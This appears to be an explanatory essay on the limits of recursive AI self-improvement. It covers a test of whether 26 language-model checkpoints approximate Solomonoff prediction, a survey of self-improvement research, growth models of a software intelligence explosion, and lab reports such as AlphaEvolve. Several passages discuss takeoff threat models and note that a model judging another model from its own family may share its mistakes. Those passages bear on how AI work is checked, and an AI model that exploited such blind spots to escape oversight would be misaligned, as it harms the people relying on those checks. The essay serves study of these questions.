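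In a related experiment, the evidence stayed fixed at 16 bits while the programs could search through longer and longer rules. With the largest search, a predictor that averaged over every rule that fitted the evidence got 74.8% of the next 64 bits right. Giving more weight to shorter rules, as Solomonoff's method does, lowered its accuracy to 65.4%. A small neural network trained on the same 16 bits got 54.4%. This shows that more computation can improve predictions from the same data. The comparison isn't fair, however, because the search programs had a list of rules that included the right one.

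### The test of 26 language models

Some researchers have suggested that language models approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Zenil reports a test of this on 26 checkpoints (saved versions of models), using measurements from a companion study he wrote with two colleagues. The models came from five families and had 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use.

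The test relies on a guarantee for any predictor that mixes the forecasts of others. If one component has weight w, the mixture can never do worse than that component by more than log2(1/w) bits on any sequence. With a weight of one tenth, the limit is 3.32 bits. The component in this test was the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a simple predictor based only on how often each symbol has appeared so far.

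The researchers built such a mixture from 177,591 short programs that print sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, plus the simple predictor at a weight of one tenth. The mixture fell at most 3.316 bits behind the simple predictor. They also had the language models predict digits one at a time and recorded how far each fell behind the simple predictor on its worst sequence. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128, so none stayed within 3.32 bits.

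But the researchers chose the weight of one tenth, and a language model might behave like a mixture that gives the simple predictor a smaller weight. On sequences of up to 256 digits, three models levelled off at about 7, 8 and 13 bits behind the simple predictor, which would fit weights between 1/128 and 1/8,192. Three others kept falling further behind, which is better evidence that they lack the guarantee altogether.

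The researchers also tested whether the models' predictions could come from any mixture of the 177,591 programs. In 80 of 91 sets of measurements they could not, and the other 11 were too noisy to tell. The test is weak because a model fails it if it gives any probability to a sequence that none of the programs prints.

Larger models weren't consistently closer to the ideal. In one family, the larger models gave more of an advantage to sequences with short descriptions, while in another they gave less. Putting a space after each digit removed much of the trend in the first family. Further training to follow instructions or to reason step by step made little difference.

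Zenil limits his claims to models that predict digits in this format. The method ignores the probability that a model assigns to other symbols, which was as much as 83% for one checkpoint. The results are evidence against the idea that these models approximate Solomonoff's predictor, but they have very little bearing on self-improvement. No model in the test trained on its own output or wrote a successor. A system can also improve its successors without resembling Solomonoff's predictor, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

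The parts of the models' predictions that no mixture could explain were more alike within a family (average correlation 0.47) than between families (0.29). A model that judges the work of another model in its family may therefore share some of its mistakes. Zenil presents the finding as exploratory because the researchers chose this comparison after an earlier one had found no family effect.

### How a survey of 1,250 papers treats the limits

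Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what each system improves and who checks the result. Only 60 of the papers, fewer than 5%, are mainly about theory, limits or safety. Nearly all the others study improvement against a fixed outside standard, often with people reviewing the outcome. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish this from open-ended self-improvement, in which a system also changes the standard it uses to evaluate itself.

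In their summary, Chen and colleagues say that the need for grounding, model collapse and the cost of computing still limit open-ended self-improvement. They focus mostly on the quality of the checks on a system's work. They rank these checks from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's evaluation of its own work, and find that systems with stronger checks have improved more.

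Studies of models that revise their own answers fit this pattern. Without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revision made the text more fluent but fixed errors of meaning less reliably.

The ranking doesn't follow the theorems' distinction between closed and open programs. Proof checkers rank highest, yet a proof checker is a fairly short program that a closed seed could contain. A panel of human judges can supply information that no closed program could generate, but its verdicts are far less reliable. So for the systems in the survey, the reliability of the check seems to matter more than whether it comes from outside.

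The survey has clear weaknesses as evidence. One person sorted the papers, largely with keyword rules. Because 74% of the papers appeared in 2026, there has been little time for anyone to repeat their results. The survey also leaves out any work that the leading laboratories haven't published.

### Economic models

People who forecast an intelligence explosion now mostly model research as a process that turns effort into progress. A common version describes the efficiency of AI software, A, by

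growth rate of A = c × S^λ / A^β,

where S is the amount of research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their progress. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in computer chips, where keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

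If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of systems that can run. S then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If λ is larger than β by 0.3, each doubling takes about 19% less time than the one before, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings in 5.3 years, though physical limits would stop the process long before that. If β is larger than λ by 0.3, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and the tenth takes six and a half years.

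Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this kind of model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and judged that acceleration was a serious possibility. The largest objection is that research also needs computing power for experiments, which better software alone may not replace. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used AI companies' spending to try to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power. They found that researchers largely could in one version of their analysis, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of leading experiments.

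Kolmogorov complexity doesn't appear in these models. A program that finds ten successive ways to halve its running time makes a thousandfold gain in the models, even if its complexity stays almost the same.

### What the laboratories' research takes in

Chen and colleagues note that Anthropic reported that its language model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026. Research may have sped up by much less than this figure suggests, since writing code is only part of the work. According to the same account, choosing which problems to work on was still a bottleneck.

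Google DeepMind reported a more direct example in 2025, also based on its own measurements. AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests score them, made one frequently used calculation 23% faster, which reduced the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1%. The system's outside input included the language models' human-written training data and the measured speed of each proposed program on real hardware.

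None of this work happens in a closed program, but some of its inputs matter less to the theorems than they might seem to. An experiment that trains a small network on stored data is a computation, so a closed program with the same data and enough time could run it. It could also run a test suite if it had a copy. But it has no way to work out new text, users' reactions or measurements of physical equipment.

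Human direction is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues divide it into judging whether a result is good and deciding what is worth evaluating. Better tests could gradually replace human judgment of results. Deciding what to evaluate depends partly on what people want, and a closed program would have no more information about that than its makers had put into the seed.
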